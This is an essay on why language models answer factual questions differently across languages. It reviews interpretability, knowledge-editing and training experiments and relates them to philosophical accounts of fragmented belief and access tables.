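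Lu and colleagues repaired the two kinds of failure separately. For conversion, they first gave the model the English answer and asked it to translate the word. It got 56.1% right, compared with 21.3% when it also had to recall the fact. Some conversion failures may therefore reflect words the model can't translate. However, although translation and conversion both relied on layers 22 to 27, the patterns of activity in those layers had an average similarity of only 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The model seems to have a better way of translating that it often doesn't use when answering a question.

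To make it do so, they averaged the model's internal state over many translation prompts, averaged it again over many factual questions, and subtracted the second average from the first:

translation vector = (mean state when translating) − (mean state when recalling a fact).

They then added this vector to the model's state at layer 21 whenever it answered a factual question. On held-out test questions where the right English answer had appeared inside the model, the share of right final answers rose from 39.56% to 67.74%. The gains were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

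A second vector was meant to improve recall. When a model answers an English question about Thailand's religion, the word "religion" often ranks first before "Buddhism" does, as if the model identified the type of answer first. At layer 16, a word for the relation ranked first in 43.30% of English prompts and 32.65% of prompts in other languages. Putting five solved examples in the prompt narrowed this difference. Lu and colleagues therefore averaged the model's state over prompts with such examples, doubled the result and added it to the model's state at layer 3 for prompts without examples. The right English answer then appeared more often. Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19.04 percentage points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

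These repairs are good evidence that the information was already in the model. The same vector is added to every question, whether it concerns Thailand's religion or Japan's currency, so it can't supply "Buddhism" for one and "yen" for the other. The difference has to come from the weights, together with the question. A vector could still raise accuracy by favouring common answers, such as "Christianity" or "mammal", but this is less likely to explain gains across ten relations and five languages, and the vectors also beat explicit translation on relations held out from the data used to make them. Further training gave higher accuracy overall than the vectors, but it is weaker evidence of what the model already contained, because it changes the weights and could add the missing facts.

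The argument applies only to errors that the repairs fix. When an error remains, the model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but the vectors fail to elicit it.

Changing the prompt can also help a model recall facts without changing its weights. Diskind and colleagues had models approach a question through other languages, and accuracy rose even on facts that appear in Wikipedia in every language they tested. A model may therefore fail to recall a fact even when its training text probably stated it in the language of the question.

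### Editing a fact in one language

The shared concept space suggests that a model stores each fact once and translates it as needed. But a model could also store separate copies and give the same answer from each, so agreement between languages doesn't show which it does. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, proposed a more direct test. They edited the model to give a particular false answer in one language, then asked it the same question in the others. If the languages share one copy, the false answer should appear in all of them.

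The researchers used models with 7 billion parameters and about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts. On average, the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. For the test, the researchers edited 500 known facts per language.

The edits spread mainly between languages with the same script. In Mistral, an English-centred model, an edit reached another language in the same script family 37.6% of the time on average. The highest average between scripts was 8.4%, in BLOOM. In a version of Mistral with extra training in Hebrew, 10% of edits carried over from Hebrew to English and 6% from English to Hebrew. Most of the models often gave matching correct answers in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, yet few edits carried over between these languages, so the models seem to have learned the same fact more than once.

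There is another explanation, which has to do with how editing works. One standard method treats a layer as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key *k* is the internal state that a question produces, and the layer's matrix *W* turns it into the value *Wk*, which carries the answer. In simplified form, the edit replaces *W* with

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*),

so that the key *k* now gives the new value *v*. Suppose the same question in Hebrew produces a different key, *k*′. The output for *k*′ changes by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*k*′ / *k*ᵀ*k*, which measures how far the two keys overlap. If the overlap is 0.2, the Hebrew question receives only a fifth of the change, and the old answer will probably survive.

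*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds this kind of failure and another. Sometimes the edit has little effect on the model's internal state in the other language. At other times it changes that state, but in a different direction than an edit made in that language would. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that the changes needed for two languages have almost nothing in common, and that editing in both at once produces nearly the sum of the two separate changes. The results also depend on the editing method. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) finds that edits made with its own method, LangEdit, can spread from one language to others.

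An edit that changes the answer in only one language shows that the model produces its answer in the other language by a route the edit did not change. That route may lead to a second copy of the fact or to information that both languages use. An edit that changes the answer in both languages is stronger evidence, because it shows that the two routes share something.

### Teaching an invented fact

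When researchers teach a model an invented fact, they avoid the problem of old answers surviving an edit, because the model can't already have a copy of that fact in another language.

Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, invented 400 people with Polish names and gave each a year of birth, a year of death and a home city in Poland. They trained several models on questions and answers about all 400 in English and about half of them in a second language too, then asked about the other half in the second language. The models answered between 7.8% (a Qwen model in Japanese) and 46.8% (a Llama model in French) of these questions correctly. Both of those models have 8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The answers were years and Polish city names, which need little or no translation, so conversion failure probably explains few of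 the errors. Size made no clear difference, and in Polish the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, did better than the one with 8 billion.

The models in that study had already learned several languages before they met the invented people. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models from scratch and mixed 2,048 invented facts into the text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wording. The researchers then fitted an equation to the models' accuracy on questions in language A:

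accuracy = *α* + *β*(A) × (appearances in A) + *β*(B) × (appearances in B).

The ratio *β*(B)/*β*(A) measures how useful it is to read a fact in the other language compared with reading it in the language of the question. It would be 100% if the two were equally useful. It was 0.9% in a small English–Arabic model, 1.9% in an English–Russian one, and 5.9% in an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters.

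To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their tokens. The measured value of reading a fact in the other copy was still −2.6%, effectively zero. The model had built similar structures for the two copies without connecting the matching words. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share half of their initial numbers, the value rose to 82.7%. In another experiment, replacing each Arabic word with an English counterpart while keeping the Arabic word order raised the value from 0.9% to 12.6%. Separate tokens are therefore an important part of the problem between real languages, but not all of it.

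These results qualify what the logit lens suggests, because a model can have similar internal states for two languages without being able to use in one what it learned in the other. The experiments don't fully establish that the model stores facts separately for each language, though, since a fact learned in Arabic may still be in the weights even if the model can't give it in English.

Unlike invented facts, real facts may appear very often in a model's training text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned the people and places in the test. The model then had to choose, in Persian, between the right answer and four close alternatives, such as other cities where Albert Einstein might have died. Most of the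 facts it had learned in English did not carry over. Those that did were mainly about subjects well known around the world. Facts about Iranian subjects, which are much rarer in English text, hardly carried over.

Frequency may also explain why languages usually agree on well-known capitals. At a value of 5.9%, reading a fact 1,000 times in English does as much as reading it 59 times in Arabic. In the experiments by Gaber and colleagues, the first appearances of a fact raised accuracy the most, so even a low value could be enough for a very common fact. The model would have to learn a rare fact in each language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which followed the model OLMo-7B through its training, also found that recall depends mainly on how often a fact appears, whatever the language. The model could recall some rare facts in other languages because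 it had learned them in English, especially when the answer involved a name.

### Finding the parts that a fact depends on

Another way to look for shared storage is to switch off parts of a model. This is easier in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* examines two such models, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters in total, and a Qwen3 model, which has 30 billion. Most layers in these models have 128 experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token.

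For each question, the researchers compared the languages in which the model answered correctly with those in which it didn't, and looked for experts that the router used more in the first group. They left out experts that were active for many different questions, and corrected for those the router generally uses for a given language. This left about 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in the Qwen3 model, out of roughly 6,000. They then switched these experts off and asked the question again in every language.

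| Experts switched off | Right answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Right answers lost, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

So a few experts, less than half a percent of the total, matter for a particular fact but not much for others, and they matter in more than one language. In GLM-4.5-Air, switching them off removed the right answer in every language for 69 of 381 questions. At least for those facts, this is hard to reconcile with the model having a fully separate copy for each language.

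About half of GLM-4.5-Air's right answers stayed right, however, and a few wrong ones became right. The researchers think the model can often reach an answer by another route. The method also provides no evidence about facts a model gets right in every language. An expert may help to retrieve a fact without storing it. In a brief further test, making the router favour the relevant experts in all languages did not help. One possible reason is that earlier layers had not supplied what those experts need, which would be consistent with recall failure.

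### Steering the answers

Some divergent answers may reflect a choice between answers the model has available in either language. Manev tested this by trying to make Gemma 3 12B answer questions in English as it does in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He sampled answers repeatedly, as in his baseline measurements, picking one of five wordings at random each time, and compared the resulting mixes of answers.

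The simplest method was a persona prompt, an instruction to take the perspective of a typical person from Germany, Spain or Bulgaria. It brought the English answers closer to the target mix in eight of nine comparisons, three for each language. Adding a steering vector to the model's internal state did the same in eight of nine. In one German comparison, the distance between the two mixes fell from 0.524 to 0.396 with the persona prompt and to 0.436 with the steering vector.

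The vectors had side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, one Bulgarian vector made the answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36. The vectors also had little effect beyond the facts they were built from. On questions about everyday customs, such as when people have dinner, Gemma chose the answer typical of the target country 32.7% of the time by default, 33.3% with steering and 86.0% with the persona prompt.

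Manev concludes that inconsistency between languages is at least partly a "selection problem", because the model can reach the answers from English but selects others by default. That seems right for his test cases, but many of them have more than one correct answer, and choosing a different correct answer differs from recovering "Ottawa" after a conversion failure. A persona prompt also does more than change the language, since it tells the model whose point of view to take.

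### Small models and large ones

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The layer-by-layer studies, the editing tests by Ifergan and colleagues and the teaching experiments all used models with at most 8 billion parameters. GLM-4.5-Air is much larger, but the experiments on it dealt with its experts and did not trace an answer from layer to layer.

Size alone may not solve the problem. The larger of the two English–Arabic models made somewhat better use of facts it had read in the other language, but with two copies of English the extra size did not help. Gaber and colleagues mention earlier research in which gaps in knowledge narrowed as models grew. They suggest that larger models learn more from each appearance of a fact, in whatever language, so accuracy can rise in every language even if reading a fact in one language still does little to help the model recall it in another.

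Outside researchers can't apply these methods to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, because the companies don't release the weights. They have to rely on the models' answers, which suggest better sharing of facts between languages than the teaching experiments do. But the success rates that Bajpai and colleagues measured in other languages don't show whether a model carried a fact over or learned it separately in each language. Large models also often reason in writing before they answer, so they can recall a fact in one language and translate it in a later step. The models in the logit lens experiments couldn't do this, because they had to answer immediately.

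## Could the model hold separate beliefs in separate compartments?

The experiments with edited and invented facts suggest that a model can learn the same fact more than once, in different places for different languages. If so, it might also learn one answer about Canada's capital for English and another for Chinese. LLaMA2 would then believe both that Ottawa is the capital and that Toronto is, and the language of the question would determine which belief guides its answer.

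### Lewis's beliefs about Princeton

Philosophers proposed compartments to explain ordinary inconsistency in people's beliefs. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), uses them to explain how he held three conflicting beliefs about a street and a railway in Princeton.

His explanation is that these beliefs formed overlapping fragments, or compartments, which came into use in different situations. One contained the belief that Nassau Street ran east–west, another the belief that the railway ran north–south, and both contained the belief that the street and the railway were parallel.

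Each compartment gives a consistent picture of the town. In the first, which would guide Lewis on Nassau Street, the street runs east–west and so does the railway, because the two are parallel. In the second, which would guide him on the train, both run north–south. He would use the belief that they were parallel in both places, so wherever he started, he would expect to get from one to the other by walking at right angles to them.

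The contradiction did little harm because Lewis never used the two compartments together. Once they merged, he came to think that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest.

Lewis applies the same idea to encyclopedias, theories and data banks, so it does not depend on anything unique to people. He says only that something about how the information is stored or used keeps it from all appearing at once. That leaves open whether the subject has two stores or uses one store in two ways.

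Robert Stalnaker, the other main source of this view, held that one person can have several belief states, each consistent in itself. Egan retells Stalnaker's example of a shrewd but inarticulate chess player who makes excellent moves while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their games. One belief state explains the moves and another explains the advice, and both are in use at the same time. A language model might likewise draw on two compartments in a single response if it reasons in English and then answers in Chinese.

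Donald Davidson divided the mind for a different purpose, to explain irrationality such as self-deception. A student who has good reason to expect to fail an exam may come to believe that they will pass, because the thought of failing is painful. Davidson puts a boundary between the two beliefs to explain how the student can hold both. Lewis's version requires only that the two beliefs stay apart, so it suits LLaMA2 better, since there is no sign that the model has any motive for believing the Toronto answer. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby groups the three philosophers together and objects that the fragments they describe usually don't correspond to anything psychological.

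### Why the contradiction does not spread

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement whatever. Let *O* be "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and *B* be "Beethoven was Canadian". Someone who believes both *O* and not-*O*, and has no compartments, can reason as follows:

1. *O*. (a belief)
2. Not-*O*. (a belief)
3. *O* or *B*. (from 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is)
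4. *B*. (from 2 and 3, because if the first part is false, the second must be true)

Now suppose that *O* is in an English compartment and that a Chinese compartment contains the belief that Toronto is the capital. Since Canada has only one capital, the Chinese belief implies not-*O*. Step 3 still works because it uses only the English belief, but step 4 fails because it needs both "*O* or *B*" from the English compartment and not-*O* from the Chinese one.

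*B* also follows directly from the single premise "*O* and not-*O*". Lewis accepts this inference but denies that the subject believes the premise. On his account, a subject believes something if at least one compartment contains it. One compartment contains *O* and the other contains not-*O*, but neither contains both. The subject therefore believes *O* and believes not-*O* without believing "*O* and not-*O*".

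Reasoning from one premise is always safe on this account, because a single premise can't mix compartments. Reasoning from two premises may produce a conclusion that no compartment contains. Even inferring "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q* can fail when the two come from different compartments. Lewis argues that this inference would survive a ban on irrelevant premises, which some logicians had hoped would keep contradictions from spreading, because nothing could be more relevant to "*p* and *q*" than *p* and *q* themselves.

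Under a stricter rule, which Lewis mentions as another reasonable option, a subject believes only what every compartment contains. The table applies both rules to the Canadian case, assuming that each compartment includes the fact that Ottawa and Toronto are in Ontario.

| Statement | English compartment | Chinese compartment | Believed if one compartment is enough | Believed only if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
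| Ottawa is the capital | yes | no | yes | no |
| Toronto is the capital | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ottawa is the capital and Ottawa is not the capital | no | no | no | no |
| The capital is in Ontario | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Under the stricter rule, LLaMA2 has no belief about which city is the capital, though it may believe that the capital is in Ontario. This removes the contradiction, but it also implies that the model doesn't believe the answer it plainly gives in English. Under Lewis's rule, the model has both beliefs but isn't guaranteed to be able to combine them.

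### Compartments as real stores

In *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain how the mind might store its beliefs, which Lewis and Stalnaker did not. They argue that compartments are separate data structures, which the mind can open independently. Several compartments may hold copies of the same belief. New information normally changes one compartment at a time. A contradiction within a compartment triggers a repair, but a contradiction between two compartments does not necessarily do so.

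Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue against the view that all of a person's beliefs form one web, which adjusts as a whole when any part of it changes. Some of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then learns in a second room that it doesn't, and stops salivating. Back in the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. Researchers find the same effect in people. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the second lesson changed only the store of beliefs that was active at the time, and returning to the first room reactivated the old one.

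In another experiment, people read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth withdrew this. Ten minutes later, 90% of the readers still mentioned these materials when answering questions about the fire. When asked why the fire spread so quickly, one reader said that oil fires are hard to put out. Yet more than 90% remembered the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the readers believed both messages and used one or the other depending on the question.

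A third finding comes from researchers who asked people what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater when three weeks had passed between them. If people used everything they knew both times, the second guess should add little. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the two guesses came from different stores.

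These findings are evidence against a web of belief that is always fully in use, but they are weaker evidence for separate stores. The readers may have kept blaming the oil and gas because the correction offered no other cause for the fire. Averaging a person's guesses would also make them more accurate if the person had one large store and drew on a different part of it each time. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two databases and having one that is only partly accessible, because they define a database partly by what the subject can retrieve from it. They add that they have no idea how to find out whether people have two databases or one, though researchers can at least inspect the internals of an open-weight model.

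Experts on bush fires provide a closer parallel to a model's divergent answers. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) describe two experiments in which they asked such experts to predict how fires would spread. Fires tend to move with the wind and uphill. When a light wind blows downhill, these influences conflict, and the fire's direction depends on which is stronger. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors in cases like this.

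The second experiment also varied the purpose of the fire. Experts expected a fire they had to bring under control to move downhill with the wind. They expected an identical fire to move uphill against the wind when it was described as a back burn, which firefighters light to starve the main fire of fuel, even though the same physical laws apply to both. Novices' predictions did not depend on the purpose in this way, so the division seems to have come with expertise.

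Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000), in *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, suggest that the experts were using a fire's purpose as a shortcut to predict its direction. Purpose is a fairly good guide because most fires that need controlling move with the wind, while firefighters light back burns where the fire is likely to climb towards the main one.

If this is right, the experts may not have contradicted themselves. A single compartment could hold the belief that back burns go uphill and other fires go with the wind. That belief is wrong about some fires, but it is consistent. LLaMA2's answers can't be reconciled this way, because the capital of Canada doesn't depend on the language of the question.

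Later experiments give better evidence of separation. In *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, Yang and Lewandowsky (2004) taught people to sort items into categories. An item's context did not predict its category, but many participants used the context to switch between two strategies. What they demonstrably knew in one context did not affect the strategy they used in the other. *Population of Linear Experts* (2004) describes such knowledge as independent parcels that may contradict each other. Like the context in these experiments, the language of a question could select a parcel without being evidence for either answer.

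### What an English and a Chinese compartment would predict

If LLaMA2 has an English and a Chinese compartment, each should contain its own stored answer about Canada's capital, and changing one should leave the other unchanged. In the editing experiments, this is roughly what happened between languages with different scripts, though an edit may also fail to spread because of a flaw in the method. Edits spread much more often between languages that share a script. The tests on GLM-4.5-Air also revealed small groups of experts on which a correct answer depended in every language. Any compartments therefore don't divide neatly by language, and some facts seem to be stored in a region that several languages share. This is compatible with Lewis's overlapping compartments, but not with a separate store for each language.

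If a model kept its beliefs in a strict compartment for each language, a fact taught in one language would stay there. This was nearly true of the models that Gaber and colleagues trained from scratch. But the Llama model that Lasik and colleagues taught in English answered nearly half of the untaught questions in French. Strict compartments can't explain that result unless English and French share one.

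These teaching experiments also cover only half of what the account needs. If a fact fails to cross from English to Chinese, it will be missing from the Chinese compartment, but that doesn't explain why "Toronto" would be there instead. To have a rival belief, the model must also have learned one, perhaps from Chinese text that mentions Toronto far more often than Ottawa.

Researchers could test this by teaching a model in English that an invented company sells bicycles, and in Chinese that it sells umbrellas. If the model has separate compartments, it should consistently answer "bicycles" in English and "umbrellas" in Chinese. If it has a single store, it should give the same answer in both languages, or switch between the two answers in both.

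They could also teach it in one language that the company has its headquarters in a certain town, and in the other that this town is on an island. If Lewis is right about conjunction, a compartmentalized model won't be able to work out in either language that the headquarters are on an island, even if it can when it learns both facts in the same language. These facts don't contradict each other, so answering habits are less likely to confuse the result.

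A stored belief should also support further conclusions. If LLaMA2 believes, in Chinese, that Toronto is the capital, it should also say in Chinese that the capital lies on one of the Great Lakes, because Toronto does and Ottawa doesn't. Asking whether the capital lies on a Great Lake requires only a yes or no, so trouble producing the Chinese word for "Ottawa" can't explain a wrong answer. The researchers would need to ask each such question in a new conversation, because a model that has just written "Toronto" may stay consistent with its own text. They would also need to check that the model knows in Chinese where both cities are.

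Lewis's beliefs changed once he put them together, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum likewise expect two conflicting stores to merge when both are active. A model can merge them only for the length of a conversation. When Mizumoto and colleagues confronted Microsoft's Copilot with its inconsistent answers, it acknowledged the inconsistency. But such an exchange does not change the weights, so without further training the same compartments remain when the next user starts a conversation.

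### What the two kinds of failure imply

Conversion failure is evidence against the compartment account. If LLaMA2's answer came from a Chinese compartment that contained "Toronto", we would expect to find "Toronto" in its middle layers, but we find "Ottawa" there. Its answer about Canada is therefore a poor example of compartmentalized belief.

Information that enters only in LLaMA2's last few layers, where wrong answers overtake right ones, would be more like a faulty habit of speech than a belief held in a Chinese compartment. It enters as the model is producing its answer, too late to guide much of the reasoning that leads up to it. And when Wang and colleagues replaced those layers with a simple calculation, the model answered "Ottawa" in Chinese.

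Recall failure fits the compartment account better. The right answer may be in an English compartment that the Chinese question does not access. But recall failure is only weak support, because the same error would occur if the model had a single store and failed to find the fact in it, or if it had never learned the fact. Much stronger support would come from a wrong answer that became the leading candidate in the middle layers every time the question was in Chinese, stayed the same when the question was reworded, and led the model to further conclusions.

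The true-or-false verdicts that Ahmad and colleagues collected may be a better place to look for such cases than the names of cities, because the models did not have to convert an answer. Researchers would need to repeat the tests with new wordings to find out which reversals are stable.

### Would a compartmentalized model be irrational?

A person who believes both that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and that it isn't seems to be making a mistake in reasoning, whatever the facts about Canada. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether we can criticize a model in the same way. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

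This standard is a coherence norm, which requires a subject's beliefs to fit together. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not should give up one of these beliefs, though the norm doesn't determine which.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that this norm applies to a model only if it has beliefs, and that a state is a belief only if it is supposed to be true. If I believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant and I'm not, my belief is defective, but I have made no mistake if I merely imagine it.

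On their view, a model that has only learned to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world internally. Its states are supposed to help it predict the training data, and a false picture of the world could do this better than a true one. If Chinese text did favour Toronto, the state that produces "Toronto" would be working as it should. Such a model would be arational, and its two answers would not violate any norm.

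Most chatbots go through further training that adjusts their weights using people's ratings of their answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if people rate truthful answers higher, being true can become part of what the model's states are supposed to achieve, and the states can become beliefs. They conclude that coherence norms apply to only some language models.

On this view, if people rated a compartmentalized model's truthfulness only in English, perhaps only its English compartment would contain beliefs. The "Toronto" in the other compartment would still be a leftover from text prediction, so the model would not have conflicting beliefs.

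The argument's own reasoning also seems to count against it. Hofweber and colleagues deny that a text predictor has beliefs because truth is useful to it only as a means of prediction. But in the later training, truth may be useful only as a means of getting a high rating. People can give high ratings to false answers that look true, and the training would then reward a state that produced such answers. If this kind of usefulness isn't enough for belief in a text predictor, it is hard to see why it should be enough after the later training.

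Bendaña and Mandelbaum avoid this dispute. They invite readers who want to keep the word "belief" for more respectable states to replace it with "information", since their claims about storage would stay the same. The compartment account can therefore be right about a model even if no norm of rationality applies to it.

Even if the norm does apply, a model with compartments isn't necessarily worse than one without. Egan compares a subject who consistently believes something false, against the evidence, with one who believes the truth in one compartment and suspends judgement in another. The second is less unified but responds better to the evidence. Similarly, a model that names Canada's capital as "Ottawa" in English but says "I don't know" in Chinese is better than one that says "Toronto" in every language, even though its answers are less uniform.

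Egan also argues that someone who can't help forming some beliefs unreliably may do well to keep them apart from the rest, so that they don't mislead every decision. A model that learns from unreliable text could benefit similarly, because an error common in one language would not spread to the others. But the same separation would also stop correct information from spreading. The editing results suggest that the separation depends largely on script, which doesn't indicate whether a text is reliable.

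How harshly we should judge the Chinese answer may depend on what information was available to the model when it answered. In *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, Greco proposes that we describe a person's evidence relative to a task, because evidence can be available for one task but not another. If no information about Ottawa is available when LLaMA2 answers in Chinese, it isn't ignoring evidence it has for that task. It would still be wrong to answer "Toronto" confidently, because lacking evidence for Ottawa doesn't give it evidence for Toronto.

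## Could the model hold one body of information that each language reaches only in part?

A model that answers wrongly in Chinese may have the right answer but be unable to use it in that language. People are often in this position. In Egan's example, Lucille can't recall the name "Gretl" but recognizes it at once. One piece of information, which comes to mind when she hears the name but not when she is asked an open question, is enough to explain this, so we don't need to give her two sets of beliefs about *The Sound of Music*.

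The philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) describe a similar gap in *Fragmentation and information access*. When Jack is asked how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when he is asked who lives in 23-H, he groans, insists that he knows, and can't say. He could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door. Elga and Rayo compare this to a phone book sorted by name, which has the same listings as one sorted by number but is of little use for finding out whose number you have.

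Language models have similar gaps within a single language. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Their direct questions ask for the item that comes second in the source text, and their reverse questions ask for the first. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce when given the surrounding text, it recalled 82.9% when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. When the right answer appeared in a list of options, reverse questions were generally no harder than direct ones. So the models, like Lucille, could recognize answers they couldn't recall. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

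If the language of a question affects access to information in the same way as the question's direction does, LLaMA2 could have a single, consistent body of information about Canada but be able to use only part of it in Chinese.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo describe such a subject with an access table. It pairs each elicitation condition, such as being asked a question in Korean, with the information the subject can use immediately in that condition. Formally, it is a function from conditions to bodies of information. In the version that Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop, the function assigns to each condition *i* a probability function *P*ᵢ. The subject then acts on the row for the present condition and ignores the others. If *V*(*a*, *w*) is how much the subject values doing *a* when the world is in state *w*, a rational subject in condition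 *i* chooses the action with the highest value of

EVᵢ(*a*) = the sum, over all states *w*, of *P*ᵢ(*w*) × *V*(*a*, *w*).

Suppose that some of LLaMA2's information about Canada is general: Toronto is the largest city, and a country's largest city is often its capital. Let this alone make the probability of being the capital 0.6 for Toronto, 0.3 for Ottawa and 0.1 for all other cities together. The model also has specific evidence, which is 100 times as likely if Ottawa is the capital as if another city is. When both kinds of information are available, Bayes' theorem gives Ottawa a probability of

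(0.3 × 100) / (0.3 × 100 + 0.7) = 0.98.

If the specific evidence is unavailable in Chinese, the access table looks like this. Cells marked † are illustrative.

| Elicitation condition | Accessible information | Probability of Ottawa | Probability of Toronto | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | General and specific† | 0.98† | 0.02† | "Ottawa"† |
| Asked in Chinese | General only† | 0.30† | 0.60† | "Toronto" |
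| Asked in Chinese, with a request to translate into English first | General and specific† | 0.98† | 0.02† | "Ottawa"† |

If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, then naming a city that has probability *p* of being right is worth 2*p* − 1. In Chinese, "Toronto" is worth 0.2, which is better than declining to answer. If a wrong answer were worth −2, "Toronto" would be worth −0.2 and the model should say that it doesn't know. The same row can therefore lead to a wrong answer or to "I don't know", depending on the value given to a wrong answer.

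In this example, the model's information does not include the falsehood that Toronto is the capital. "Toronto" is a reasonable guess from incomplete information. This account has an advantage over separate compartments because it does not need a source for a false belief. It can also be tested, since a guess should be less firm than an answer from full information. Piratla and colleagues found that most divergent answers come from lower confidence, not from a different preferred answer, which fits this account well. If LLaMA2 answered "Toronto" nearly every time, however the question was worded, it would be less plausible that the answer was a guess. An access table could still describe the model, since Elga and Rayo count falsehoods as information, but it would no longer describe one consistent body of information.

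The request to translate in the third row contains no information about Canada, so if it changes the answer to "Ottawa", the model must already have had the information it needed. Elga and Rayo make a similar point with the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "MT". Most people who struggle with it already know how to spell "dreamt". When they find the answer, they gain access to that knowledge for a new purpose.

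Diskind and colleagues tested such requests on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instructed the models, in the language of the question, to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Accuracy rose by 12 points on general facts and by 9 on facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. When the models reasoned in the original language instead, accuracy rose by 7 and 6 points, so only about 5 and 3 points of the gain seem to come from switching to English. The entry for LLaMA2 is still a guess.

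Conditions can also differ in what the subject has to do with the information. Elga and Rayo cite a patient with brain damage who couldn't say how a slot was angled, or hold a card at the same angle, but could easily post the card through the slot. LLaMA2's conversion failure is a little like this. The model can't use the "Ottawa" in its middle layers to write the Chinese name, but might still be able to use it to answer a yes-or-no question.

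*NaijaFacts* (2026) varied the language of the answer in this way. It asked models questions about Nigeria in Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa, and had them answer either in the same language or in English. Switching to English changed no model's accuracy by more than 2 points. *NaijaFacts* concludes that the models lack the facts. The result makes conversion failure unlikely, but the questions stayed in the Nigerian languages, so it could also be that the models have the facts and fail to recall them when asked in those languages.

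### Why "believes both" says too little

We could say more simply that LLaMA2 believes both that Ottawa is the capital and that Toronto is. Elga and Rayo show what this leaves out with the example of an eyewitness to a crime. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from line-ups, but when she works with a police artist, she confidently produces a sketch of a fat, beardless face.

She doesn't hesitate in either task, so it would be wrong to call her uncertain. We could say that she believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't, but this would equally describe a second witness who picks beardless men from line-ups and sketches bearded ones. The two would behave differently in every line-up. An access table distinguishes them because it pairs each description of the man with a task.

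Similarly, "believes both" would fit a model that answered "Toronto" in English and "Ottawa" in Chinese, so someone who wants to know which answer a user will get needs the table.

### How finely to divide the conditions

A table with a single row is a unified model of belief, and it fails for the reasons Egan gives. A table with a row for every prompt would fit everything the language model does, but it would be just a list of prompts and answers.

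Elga and Rayo require the conditions to be fine enough to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of them. They offer no formula for balancing these requirements. For a language model, we could divide the conditions using one set of questions and check how well the resulting table predicts the answers to another set. With 12 languages, five wordings and the choice of whether to let the model reason first, the finest table has 120 rows. If wording makes no difference, a table with 24 rows will predict new answers just as well.

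Script may matter more than language for dividing the conditions. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, studied five models on questions about local facts, each with a known source language. They estimated how the chance of a right answer depends on several factors together, including the model, the source language and how well the model reads the language of the question. The chance was higher when the question and the source shared a script, by 12.1 percentage points on one set of questions and 13.3 on the other. After accounting for script, they found no significant effect of the two languages being the same or belonging to the same family.

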